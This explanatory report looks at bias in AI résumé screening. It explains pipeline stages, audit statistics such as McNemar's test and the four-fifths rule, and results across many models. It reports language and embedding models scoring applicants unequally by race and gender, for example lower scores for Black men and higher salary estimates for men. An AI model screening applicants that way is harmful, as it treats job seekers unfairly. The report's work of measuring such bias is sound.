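# Bias in AI résumé screening and whether company policy, values and instructions in the prompt reduce it

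## What is AI résumé screening, and what does configuring a model for it mean?

AI résumé screening is the use of machine-learning software to score, rank or reject job applications, usually before a recruiter looks at them. Employers use it mainly because they receive so many applications. Jobscan, a company that sells résumé software, reports in its *Applicant Tracking System (ATS) Usage Report* (2026) that one of its own openings, for a visual designer, drew more than 1,400 applications.

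Older screening tools matched keywords or learned from records of past hiring. Some employers and software vendors now use general-purpose language models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, which are trained on a broad range of text. An employer can direct such a model in ordinary English by telling it to disregard race and gender, pasting in the company's policies and values, or describing the skills the hiring team lacks. Researchers disagree about whether any of this makes the model treat applicants more fairly, partly because they have tested different tools at different stages of hiring.

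### One application, from upload to recruiter

Suppose that 400 people apply for a job as payroll analyst at Northgate Freight, an invented company. Their résumés go into an applicant tracking system, the database in which an employer stores and sorts applications. Software there parses each file, extracting the text and sorting it into fields such as employers, dates, degrees and skills. This step can introduce mistakes. California State University, Long Beach warns students in *Understanding Applicant Tracking Systems (ATS) Software Before Submitting a Resume* that one system may miss abbreviations and another may be unable to read tables or images. If an applicant listed a payroll certificate in a table, the later stages may never receive it.

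Next comes retrieval. An embedding model turns the résumé and the job description into two long lists of numbers, built so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a résumé *r* and a job post *p* it is

cos(*r*, *p*) = (*r* · *p*) / (|*r*| |*p*|),

the product of the two lists, multiplied number by number and summed, divided by their lengths. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls toward 0 as the texts have less in common. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best*, built a research version of this pipeline. In it a résumé's rank is one plus the number of résumés with a higher similarity, and only the top *n* go on. If 52 of Northgate's other applicants sit closer to the job description, this applicant ranks 53rd. If Northgate passes on fifty, the application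 ends there, perhaps over a difference in the second decimal place.

Small changes to a résumé can affect whether it makes such a cut-off. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested four commercial embedding models and found that trivial edits, such as adding ten typos or removing line breaks, moved résumés in and out of the top ranks. Sometimes these edits had as large an effect as changing the name to one that suggests another race or gender.

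If the applicant is among the fifty, a general-purpose language model then receives the job description and the résumé and returns a score or a yes or no. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes a test of how consistent such scores were on two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. The investigators posted ten identical job listings and sent the same CV to each. Both platforms gave the CV different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Both also rated a generic CV written by ChatGPT above one written by a person, although the ChatGPT version named no companies or universities.

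Talenteria says on its website that it uses ChatGPT for initial screening, but Privacy International could not tell how much of the scoring ChatGPT does. The test is therefore better evidence about the two products than about language models in general. Still, a language model normally generates text with some randomness, which alone could make a score vary from one run to the next.

The model may also write a short summary of each remaining résumé, so the recruiter may be judging the applicant on text the applicant did not write. Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant had three language models write summaries of 100 or 200 words, then compared the summaries' tone, reading ease and length, because these features can sway readers.

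The last step, in principle, is review by a recruiter. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered, so they are not a random sample, though volunteers are probably more careful than most. Even an attentive recruiter at Northgate sees only fifty of the 400 applicants.

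Few employers will run all of these stages. A small firm might paste résumés into a chatbot one at a time, while a large one might stop at the similarity ranking.

### Three kinds of tool

The phrase "AI screening" covers machines that work quite differently, and an employer has a different means of correcting each.

Developers train a résumé classifier on an employer's old applications, each labeled with what happened to the applicant, until its predictions fit the labels. It can then predict only that outcome. If earlier recruiters favored men, favoring men helps it predict their decisions. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which marked down graduates of all-women's colleges, is a well-known example. An employer that dislikes the results has to change the data or the training, because the classifier can't take written instructions.

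An embedding model needs no hiring records, because it has already learned from a great deal of text which words and passages tend to go together. It turns each text into a list of numbers, which can be compared to find the résumés most similar to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, simulated this kind of screening with 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions and three embedding models, keeping the most similar 10% of résumés for each job. Their models accept a short written instruction along with the text, and they tried ten versions of it, but an instruction can only shift the numbers. Wilson and Caliskan call their models "large language models", which is accurate, since developers built them from language models. A headline about language models discriminating in hiring may therefore rest on a similarity ranking rather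 than on a model's answers to questions about applicants.

A general-purpose language model also learned from broad text, and its developers then trained it further to follow instructions. The employer writes a prompt instead of training the model, so the same model can draft a job advertisement and score the applicants. Unwanted associations can come from the training text, as with an embedding model, but they can also come from the prompt, which the employer controls.

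Commercial products mix these tools, and buyers often cannot see the mixture.

### How many employers use them

The better surveys cover AI in human resources (HR) or recruiting as a whole and do not separate general-purpose models from other AI. *The State of AI in HR 2026* reports on a December 2025 survey by SHRM, the main US association of HR professionals. In that survey, 39% of respondents had AI in their HR functions, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. Among organizations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. These percentages are only approximate, because SHRM drew respondents from its own panel, did not weight the answers, and gives the sample as 1,908 people in one place and 1,722 in another.

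*The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026) lists résumé screening among the common uses of AI in HR but doesn't give the share of organizations that do it. In February 2025, an older survey by SHRM found that 43% of organizations used AI for HR tasks, 51% used it to support recruiting, and 44% used it to screen résumés. The 51% can't be a share of all organizations, because it is larger than the 43%. Presumably each figure is a share of the group before it. If so, about one organization in ten (0.43 × 0.51 × 0.44 ≈ 0.10) was screening résumés with AI in early 2025.

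Government data also suggest modest use among firms, though estimates depend heavily on the counting method. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly a tenth of those asked. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in any business function. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share to 32%. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census Bureau's 18% with an employment-weighted estimate of 78% from a different survey. Most firms are small, but most applications go to larger ones, so the weighted figures are closer to what a job seeker encounters.

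Much higher figures circulate, especially the claim that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use AI to hire. One source of this claim is a January 2023 hearing at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law. Michigan Public's *Can bots discriminate?* (2023) reported that the EEOC's chair, Charlotte Burrows, said 83% of employers and 99% of the Fortune 500 used "some form of automated tool" in hiring. The HR Policy Association quotes Burrows introducing the figure with "By some estimates". An automated tool can be a keyword filter, and ChatGPT had been released only two months before the hearing.

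A second source is Jobscan, which checks the careers pages of the Fortune 500 each year for signs of an applicant tracking system. It detected one at 492 companies (98.4%) in 2024 and at 487 in 2026. Fortune (2025) cited 492 companies with tracking systems as evidence that AI hiring tools are ubiquitous, and Wilson and Caliskan give 98.4% as the share of the Fortune 500 that use AI in hiring. Both figures match Jobscan's 2024 count, but Jobscan counted tracking systems, which are databases that may or may not include AI.

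Vendor polls also produce high estimates. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, from a company that sells a résumé builder, reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. SHRM's 27% for recruiting is the safer estimate to use, though it is probably too low for the very largest employers.

### Building up a prompt

Configuration, as the word is used here, means text that an employer adds to the model's prompt. Usually it goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each résumé. Northgate might begin with the task and the job description:

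> You screen applications for Northgate Freight's recruiters. Compare the résumé with the job description. Give a score from 1 to 10, then answer "advance" or "reject" with a two-sentence reason.
>
> Job: payroll analyst, full time. Required: three years of payroll work and strong spreadsheet skills. Preferred: experience with payroll in more than one state.

The task fixes the form of the answer, and the job description supplies the standard. A model with only this much and the résumé is an unconfigured model. It is the natural baseline, since any claim that configuration helps is a claim about the difference from it. Northgate could then add an anti-bias instruction:

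> Do not let race, gender, age or any other protected trait affect the score. Do not infer such traits from names, schools, clubs or dates.

The purpose is to stop the model from using information that is in front of it, or that it could work out. Some employers would go on to add company context, meaning text about the employer itself:

> Northgate is an equal-opportunity employer and promotes on merit. We value plain speaking, and we look for people who commit for the long term.

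This paragraph does two jobs. The policy sentence repeats the anti-bias message in the company's own voice, while the values give the model new grounds for preferring one applicant to another. Finally there might be a team-skills profile, a description of what the team can and cannot already do:

> The payroll team's five members are strong in tax filing, but none of them can write database queries. The team needs someone who can.

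The profile replaces a general idea of a good payroll analyst with a specific gap to fill. An applicant with ordinary payroll experience and good database skills should now rank higher, regardless of who they are. A concrete standard might also reduce the influence of applicants' names, but experiments are needed to test this.

None of these layers changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Configuration changes only the input. Any association the model learned between certain names and certain jobs remains, and the added text has to counteract it for every résumé. If Northgate deletes the paragraph, the unconfigured model screens the next applicant.

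The text can also affect only a model that receives it. In Northgate's pipeline, the embedding model had removed 350 applicants before the language model received the anti-bias instruction. This matters because Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant traced most of the bias in their pipeline to the retrieval stage.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Under US law, an employer's use of a configured model can be discriminatory whether or not the discrimination is intentional. Wilson and Caliskan note that 2022 EEOC guidance held employers responsible for both kinds of discrimination when their selection procedures involve AI. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in January 2025, but the underlying statutes did not change.

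Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, such as race, sex or an age of 40 or over. Michigan Public describes an EEOC lawsuit against a tutoring company over an age cut-off. An applicant discovered the cut-off only when she applied again for the same job with a different birth date. Everything else about her was the same, so the birth date explained the different result. Researchers use the same logic in paired-résumé audits, where they change only the name on a résumé.

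Disparate impact means that a neutral practice selects one group at a markedly lower rate, without sufficient job-related justification. Michigan Public gives the example of a chatbot that rejects every applicant with a gap in employment. The rule mentions no protected trait, but it most affects people who stopped work for medical treatment or the birth of a child. Swapping the name on a résumé would not reveal this bias, because the chatbot would reject the same résumé under any name. Auditors look for it by comparing the selection rates of whole groups as impact ratios.

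Northgate's prompt could run into both problems. Its anti-bias instruction targets disparate treatment, but the prompt also asks for people who "commit for the long term", and a model might well take a two-year gap on a résumé as a sign that the applicant won't. The model could then follow the anti-bias instruction fully and still reject more mothers than fathers.

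## How is discrimination by a screening model measured?

Hiring records alone rarely show disparate treatment. If an employer calls back fewer Black applicants than White ones, race may be the reason, or the résumés may differ in ways that the records don't capture. Economists avoided this problem by writing the résumés themselves. Researchers who audit language models use the same design and compare their results with those for human employers.

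### Field experiments on human employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Most ads received two stronger and two weaker résumés. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh. The two groups of résumés were therefore alike on average except for the names.

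Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Having a White name raised the callback rate by the same amount as eight additional years of experience. Employers whose ads said they were "Equal Opportunity Employers" treated applicants with Black names no better than other employers did.

Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger version in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, usually four Black-White pairs per job, and recorded whether the employer contacted the applicant within 30 days. Employers contacted 25.1% of White-named applicants and 23.0% of Black-named applicants, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The 20% of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants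 lost.

The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but some companies clearly favored men and others women, with a standard deviation between companies of 2.7 points. An audit that reported only the average would have missed these differences. It could also miss bias in a model that prefers women for some occupations and men for others.

Both experiments stop at the employer's first contact with an applicant. Kline and colleagues point out that such a study can miss bias at later stages of hiring, or against applicants whose qualifications fall outside the range of the fictitious résumés.

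### The callback gap and McNemar's test

A language model is easier to audit than an employer. Recruiters might notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so field researchers vary the layouts and work histories and space out the applications. A model that gets each résumé in a separate call has no record of the previous one, so an auditor can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name.

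In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models this way. They took 6,006 real entry-level job postings and created four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The prompt told the model to act as an HR hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. They set the model's randomness to zero so that it would give its most likely answer each time.

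The callback gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes", in percentage points:

callback gap = [P(yes | White name) − P(yes | Black name)] × 100.

A positive number means the model favors White-named applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model in the study (2023), advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. It gave both applicants the same answer in the other 22,628 pairs, so these pairs cancel out. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

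Could luck produce such a split? McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. If race made no difference, each of these 1,396 pairs would be like a coin toss, and they would divide into about 698 and 698. With *b* for the pairs that favored the White-named applicant and *c* for the pairs that favored the Black-named one, the statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

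(The 1 is a small correction for using whole-number counts.) By chance alone, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a value of 186.

The statistic grows with the number of pairs as well as the size of the gap, so a large statistic doesn't necessarily mean a large gap. With a tenth of the data and the same proportions, the split would be about 95 pairs to 44, and the statistic would be 18. With 240 pairs, the expected split would be roughly ten to four, and the statistic would be 1.8, which is not significant. An employer that tested GPT-3.5-turbo on a couple of hundred résumés could easily have concluded that the model was fair.

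McNemar's test also treats every pair as independent, but four pairs share each posting. Gao and colleagues therefore repeatedly resampled whole postings and recalculated the gap, and 95% of the results fell between 1.82 and 2.43 points. Testing many models also makes a false alarm more likely. Fourteen independent tests of unbiased models, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would produce at least one about half the time. Two of the smaller gaps in the study were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests.

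The gap can also be near zero when the name changes the result for many individual applicants. One model in the study, GPT-oss-120b, gave different answers to the two applicants in 2,803 pairs, almost 12% of the total. These split nearly evenly, 1,382 to 1,421, so neither race lost out on average. Any change of name might change as many borderline results. Comparing two White names, or two Black names, would show how much of the effect is due to race.

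Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo's gap as larger than the gap among human employers, which they put at 1.6 percentage points. Kline and colleagues' headline estimate for employers is 2.1 points, about the same as the model's gap. But the model said yes to about 91% of applicants, while the employers contacted about 24%, so a gap of two points is proportionally much larger for the employers.

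### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio takes the overall rate into account by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so equal rates give 1. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The table shows this ratio for the two field experiments and for two invented tools that each have the same 2.12-point gap as GPT-3.5-turbo.

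| Case | Favored group's rate | Other group's rate | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 | 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 0.92 |
| Lenient tool | 60% | 57.88% | 2.12 | 0.96 |
| Strict tool | 10% | 7.88% | 2.12 | 0.79 |

The two tools have the same callback gap, but the lenient one passes the four-fifths rule and the strict one fails it. A gap of 2.12 percentage points fails only when the favored group's callback rate is below 10.6%. Northgate advances 50 of its 400 applicants, or 12.5%, which is not far above that threshold.

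When a tool's callback rate is very high, the impact ratio can make a real difference look trivial. GPT-3.5-turbo had a 91% callback rate and an impact ratio of about 0.98, but it rejected Black-named applicants about a quarter more often than White-named ones.

When a model gives scores, the choice of cut-off can change which group has the higher selection rate. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. When applicants needed at least a 3, selection rates were nearly equal across racial groups. White applicants had higher rates at a cut-off of 4, while Black and Hispanic applicants had higher rates at 5. The estimates were imprecise even with 801 people, so some of this variation may be noise. The researchers also had to code each applicant's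 race and gender from interview videos, because the applicants had not reported them. A paired audit avoids that problem because the auditor assigns the names.

### Passing one test and failing the other

A paired audit tests for disparate treatment and an impact ratio for disparate impact, and neither result implies the other.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to Northgate, and its model rejects everyone with a two-year employment gap and advances half of the rest. If 10% of the men and 30% of the women have such gaps, the model advances 45% of the men and 35% of the women. The model fails on impact ratio, at 0.78, but would pass a paired audit.

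The impact ratio can also miss discrimination. Suppose that Black applicants for another job are slightly better qualified on average, so that a model that can't see names would advance 42% of them and 40% of White applicants. A model that penalizes Black names could advance 40% of each group. Its impact ratio would be 1, but a large enough paired audit would detect the penalty.

Gaebler and colleagues ran both tests on the same applications because they could not tell from the impact ratios alone whether the model was biased or the groups differed in qualifications. For the paired test, they made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and found moderate differences in the ratings. They warn that a model can ignore names and pass the paired test but still penalize a group based on other details in the application. In their own pool, removing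 names and pronouns barely changed the impact ratios.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) connects the two approaches to an older dispute between individual fairness, which means treating similar people alike, and group fairness, which means similar outcomes across groups. Whether an impact ratio below 0.8 is unjust depends partly on whether the requirement that produced it is necessary for the job, and no statistic can determine that. A gap in a paired audit is easier to interpret because the two applicants were otherwise the same.

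### One résumé at a time, in pairs or in a list

Audits of the same models can still produce different results, often because auditors present the résumés differently. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and had them choose the better candidate. They chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When the models scored the same CVs one at a time on a scale of 1 to 10, women's scores were higher by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no single model showed a significant difference.

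One likely reason is that a ten-point scale produces many ties. A model that has to pick a winner must break the tie, and the applicant's name may be enough to do that. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, let models decline to choose. A sound model should always decline when two applicants are equally qualified, but the models didn't do so reliably. If the auditor forces a choice between such applicants, each group should win about half the time.

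Even when a model scores each résumé separately, a one-point difference can keep a résumé off the shortlist if an employer uses the scores to make one, though it would hardly change an average. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) had 18 models score 41 versions of a résumé for each of 100 jobs, on a scale of 1 to 100. The versions had the same job qualifications but different languages, hobbies and activities, which hinted at ethnicity and gender. For each group, the researchers counted the share of jobs in which at least one of its résumés got the highest of the 41 scores. If a model treated all the versions equally, they would tie and every group's share would be 100%.

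An audit should use the same format as the employer's own screening. A forced choice between two near-identical applicants is quite realistic for an employer choosing between two finalists, but an employer that scores each résumé and advances everyone above a fixed mark learns little from it.

### Order of presentation

When a prompt contains two applicants, their order can affect which one the model chooses. In Rozado's hiring experiment, the models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favored the first position, and the other leaned toward the second. This effect was larger than the preference for women. In his other study, which covered promotions, loans, university admissions and similar decisions, 20 models picked the first-listed person 57.2% of the time when being chosen was desirable. When it was undesirable, as with layoffs, Rozado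 found little or no effect of order.

If a model favors the candidate listed first, an audit that always lists the man first will show a preference for men that has nothing to do with gender. Auditors usually correct for this by running every comparison twice, swapping the order, and averaging the results. Labels can also create a false preference. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. The difference between men and women disappeared once he alternated the labels.

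Another solution is to have the model score each résumé in its own prompt, so order can't affect the result. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) does this and then compares the two scores.

Averaging over both orders makes the audit fair, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the employer's software happens to list second. To correct for order in actual screening, the employer would also have to average over both orders, as Rozado recommends.

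### What a name signals

Names can signal social class as well as race, so if the Black names in an audit also suggest a poorer family, the gap may partly reflect class. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to compare the education of mothers who had chosen each name, and found little relation between the mothers' education and callbacks. Kline and colleagues tested whether callbacks varied between first names of the same race and sex, and could not detect an effect. Race therefore seems to explain most of the difference among human employers. These results don't necessarily apply to language models, which may have learned different associations with the same names.

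A name can also fail to signal race. Maurice and Jerome were distinctively Black names in the birth records, but many people surveyed in Chicago did not recognize them as Black, so Bertrand and Mullainathan dropped them. Gaebler and colleagues ran a similar check by asking their models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. This confirms that the names signal race, but they may also signal other things.

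Very distinctive names make the test sensitive, but many Black applicants don't have them, so the measured gap applies to applicants with names like those in the study.

### One prompt or many

Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models with a single prompt, which makes the models easy to compare but doesn't show how much the results depend on the prompt's wording. Castleman and colleagues tried three versions of their prompts and got similar results. Gaebler and colleagues created four rewordings of their prompt by having GPT-4 translate it into a foreign language and back, and the differences between groups changed only modestly across these versions.

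Changing what a prompt contains is a stronger test for bias than rewording it. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) reports an audit of three models in which researchers tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, looser instructions and mentions of "culture fit". Race and gender effects stayed very small, but a modest preference for candidates who looked more experienced appeared when the prompt was casual. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) examines whether four models that showed minimal bias in a simple test still do so when the prompt includes realistic detail. A result from one bare prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat candidates when an employer's prompt also includes its values and policies.

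### Positive controls

A callback gap of zero may mean that the model is fair, that it advances nearly everyone, or that it makes little use of the résumé. A positive control separates these cases by including a difference that should affect the model's decisions. *Minimal But Conditional* criticizes earlier audits for rarely confirming that their method could detect bias.

Castleman and colleagues built their control from 186 real job descriptions. For each job, they generated a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed some of those qualifications to make a weaker version, or added some of the employer's preferred ones to make a stronger version. They therefore knew which candidate was better without relying on recruiters, who may be biased themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, where random guessing would give 50%. Many other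 models scored below 95%, and they were less accurate when the two résumés were similar.

The test résumés also need to score below the maximum. If every one already scores 100 out of 100, the model can't score a favored group higher. Tan and colleagues gave their baseline résumés small flaws, such as slightly too little experience, so that a hint of ethnicity or gender could raise a score as well as lower it.

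A model that passes this kind of control responds to qualifications, but it may still weigh them differently for different groups. Bertrand and Mullainathan found an early example of this. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-named applicants, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-named applicants, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Castleman and colleagues propose testing models for this directly by giving the better résumé to one group and the weaker one to another, then swapping them. If the model makes more mistakes in one arrangement than in the other, the name is outweighing real qualifications.

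## How do unconfigured models treat race and gender?

When given only a job and a résumé, most general-purpose language models released since 2024 either treat applicants of different races and genders about equally or slightly favor women and Black applicants. In yes-or-no screening, the gaps are usually under two percentage points. However, one large audit of these models found lower scores for Black men, and another found higher salary estimates for men. Human employers in field experiments favored White applicants, and so did the embedding models in the best-known early study.

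### The first audits

In an early study, first published in 2024, Wilson and Caliskan simulated résumé retrieval by putting different names on the same résumés and comparing how often each group reached the top 10% for a job. According to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), the three embedding models favored White-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%. The models never favored Black men's names over White men's.

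The 85% is a share of tests, so it measures how consistently the models favored White names, not how strongly. Some news reports obscured this distinction. ZME Science wrote that résumés with Black names "were selected only 8.6% of the time", but 8.6% is the share of tests in which the models favored Black names. These were embedding models, so the result applies to a retrieval stage like Northgate's.

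Audits of models that generate text had mixed results. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) reports that GPT gave modestly lower scores to women for jobs held mostly by men, and to people of color in fields dominated by White workers, in line with familiar stereotypes. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) instead found that seven of the ten models it tested were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare.

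In their paired test of teaching applications, Gaebler and colleagues changed each applicant's title and pronouns as well as the name. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities of similar rank, because some colleges suggest a race or gender. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White ones. Mistral's models showed smaller racial differences than the others. GPT-3.5 gave similar results when it received the résumé without the interview transcript.

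The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covers eleven models, all current in July 2024. Its supplemental material converts the ratings into hiring rates. The gaps in those rates are a few percentage points and are largest at the strictest cut-off, where only applicants with the top rating would advance.

### Higher scores for women, lower scores for Black men

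An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test, in which GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. They drew each résumé's education, work history and skills at random from realistic distributions, then gave it a random name. Individual résumés differ, but with so many of them, the race and gender groups have similar qualifications on average.

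Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. Pooling men and women hides much of the difference by race, because Black women's 0.16-point lead over White women partly offsets Black men's lower scores. On average, Black applicants scored only 0.07 points below White applicants, a gap too small to distinguish confidently from chance.

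GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so the average gap of 0.30 points out of 100 could mean that about 6% of Black men lost five points and the rest lost nothing. With a pass mark of 80, which about 35% of résumés reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar White men. Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those White men, and White women were 1.4 percentage points more likely.

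The pattern held in jobs with many women and jobs with few, and when the prompt contained a full job posting instead of only a title. However, GPT-3.5 favored women more and penalized Black men less when applicants came from California or New York than when they came from Florida, Georgia or Texas. An and colleagues connect this to the states' politics, but call the evidence only suggestive because it comes from five states.

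The researchers later added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than White men, according to the researchers' own account in VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). The lower scores for Black men are therefore not limited to one old model.

### Choosing between a man and a woman

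The preference for women is clearest when a model must choose between a man and a woman. All 22 models in Rozado's hiring experiment picked the woman significantly more often, even though the experiment swapped the two candidates' CVs halfway through. The models chose women more often in all 70 occupations, and the difference was statistically significant in all but carpentry. Neither larger models nor models that reason at length before answering were less biased than the others.

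The way gender was signaled also affected the results. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the women's share of wins from 56.9% to 58.9%. Adding pronouns after a name helped both men and women, and candidates with pronouns beat those without them 53% of the time.

Rozado also found slight stereotyping in addition to the general preference for women. The models chose the woman more often in occupations where women make up more of the US workforce (a correlation of 0.48). A man would therefore face a larger disadvantage when applying for a nursing job than for a carpentry job.

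More recent models show a similar preference in Japan. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) compares scores for 2,976 pairs of identically qualified men and women. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 all scored women significantly higher, while Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant difference. The gap averaged 0.16 points across the five models.

### Fourteen models from 2023 to 2026

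Gao and colleagues provide the best comparison across model generations because they gave every model the same prompt and the same applicants. The table shows each model's callback gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the model favored White or male applicants, and a negative number means it favored Black or female applicants. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of models tested.

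| Model | Release | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | June 2025 | −0.37* | −0.03* |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16* | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
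| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | November 2025 | −0.40* | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favored White and male applicants. Of the thirteen later models, seven significantly favored Black applicants and six showed no reliable racial gap. Nine of the twelve later models with gender results favored women.

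Most of the later gaps are under one percentage point, but Claude 3 Haiku favored women by 5.8 points while advancing only about a quarter of applicants. That works out to roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, an impact ratio of about 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. No other gap in the table is close to that threshold.

Gao and colleagues describe the change of direction as a reversal between model generations, but only one of the fourteen models, GPT-3.5-turbo, belongs to the earlier generation, which weakens the evidence. The gaps also show no steady trend after 2023. OpenAI's small models went from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14 on race, which looks like an overcorrection that later shrank. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the table, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black applicants. Two Llama models released four months apart have gaps of −3.01 and −0.16, so a model's release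 date is a poor guide to its behavior.

The table also reports only one race gap per model, with men and women combined. If a later model favored Black women and penalized Black men, as GPT-3.5 did in the study by An and colleagues, the two effects could cancel out and leave a gap near zero.

### Higher salary estimates for men

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) report the clearest exception on gender in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral then estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The male versions received a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year, or 0.98% to 2.82% of the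 average for the female versions.

However, the versions differed in more than the name. In one example, the woman was "Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her)" and a "people manager", and the man was "Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him)" and a "technical lead". Words such as "empathetic" appeared only in women's versions, and words such as "decisive" only in men's. Work history, education and skills stayed the same, but a recruiter might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager.

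To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues rewrote 300 of the résumés so that some paired a man's name with the wording from a woman's version, and others did the reverse. They tested four models, because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 by then. In the ordinary-recruiter role, changing only the name, honorific and pronouns from female to male raised the estimate by $1,208 for DeepSeek (59% of its total gap), $1,171 for Llama (36%) and $911 for Mistral (32%). The wording accounted for the rest of each gap. Changing the name, honorific and pronouns had no detectable effect on GPT-4o-mini's estimate.

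In the senior role they mattered only for Llama, where they made up 54% of the gap. The wording raised men's estimates by $824 to $2,245 across all four models and both roles. These shares are rough because they come from only 300 résumés, but the wording clearly accounts for a large part of the headline gap.

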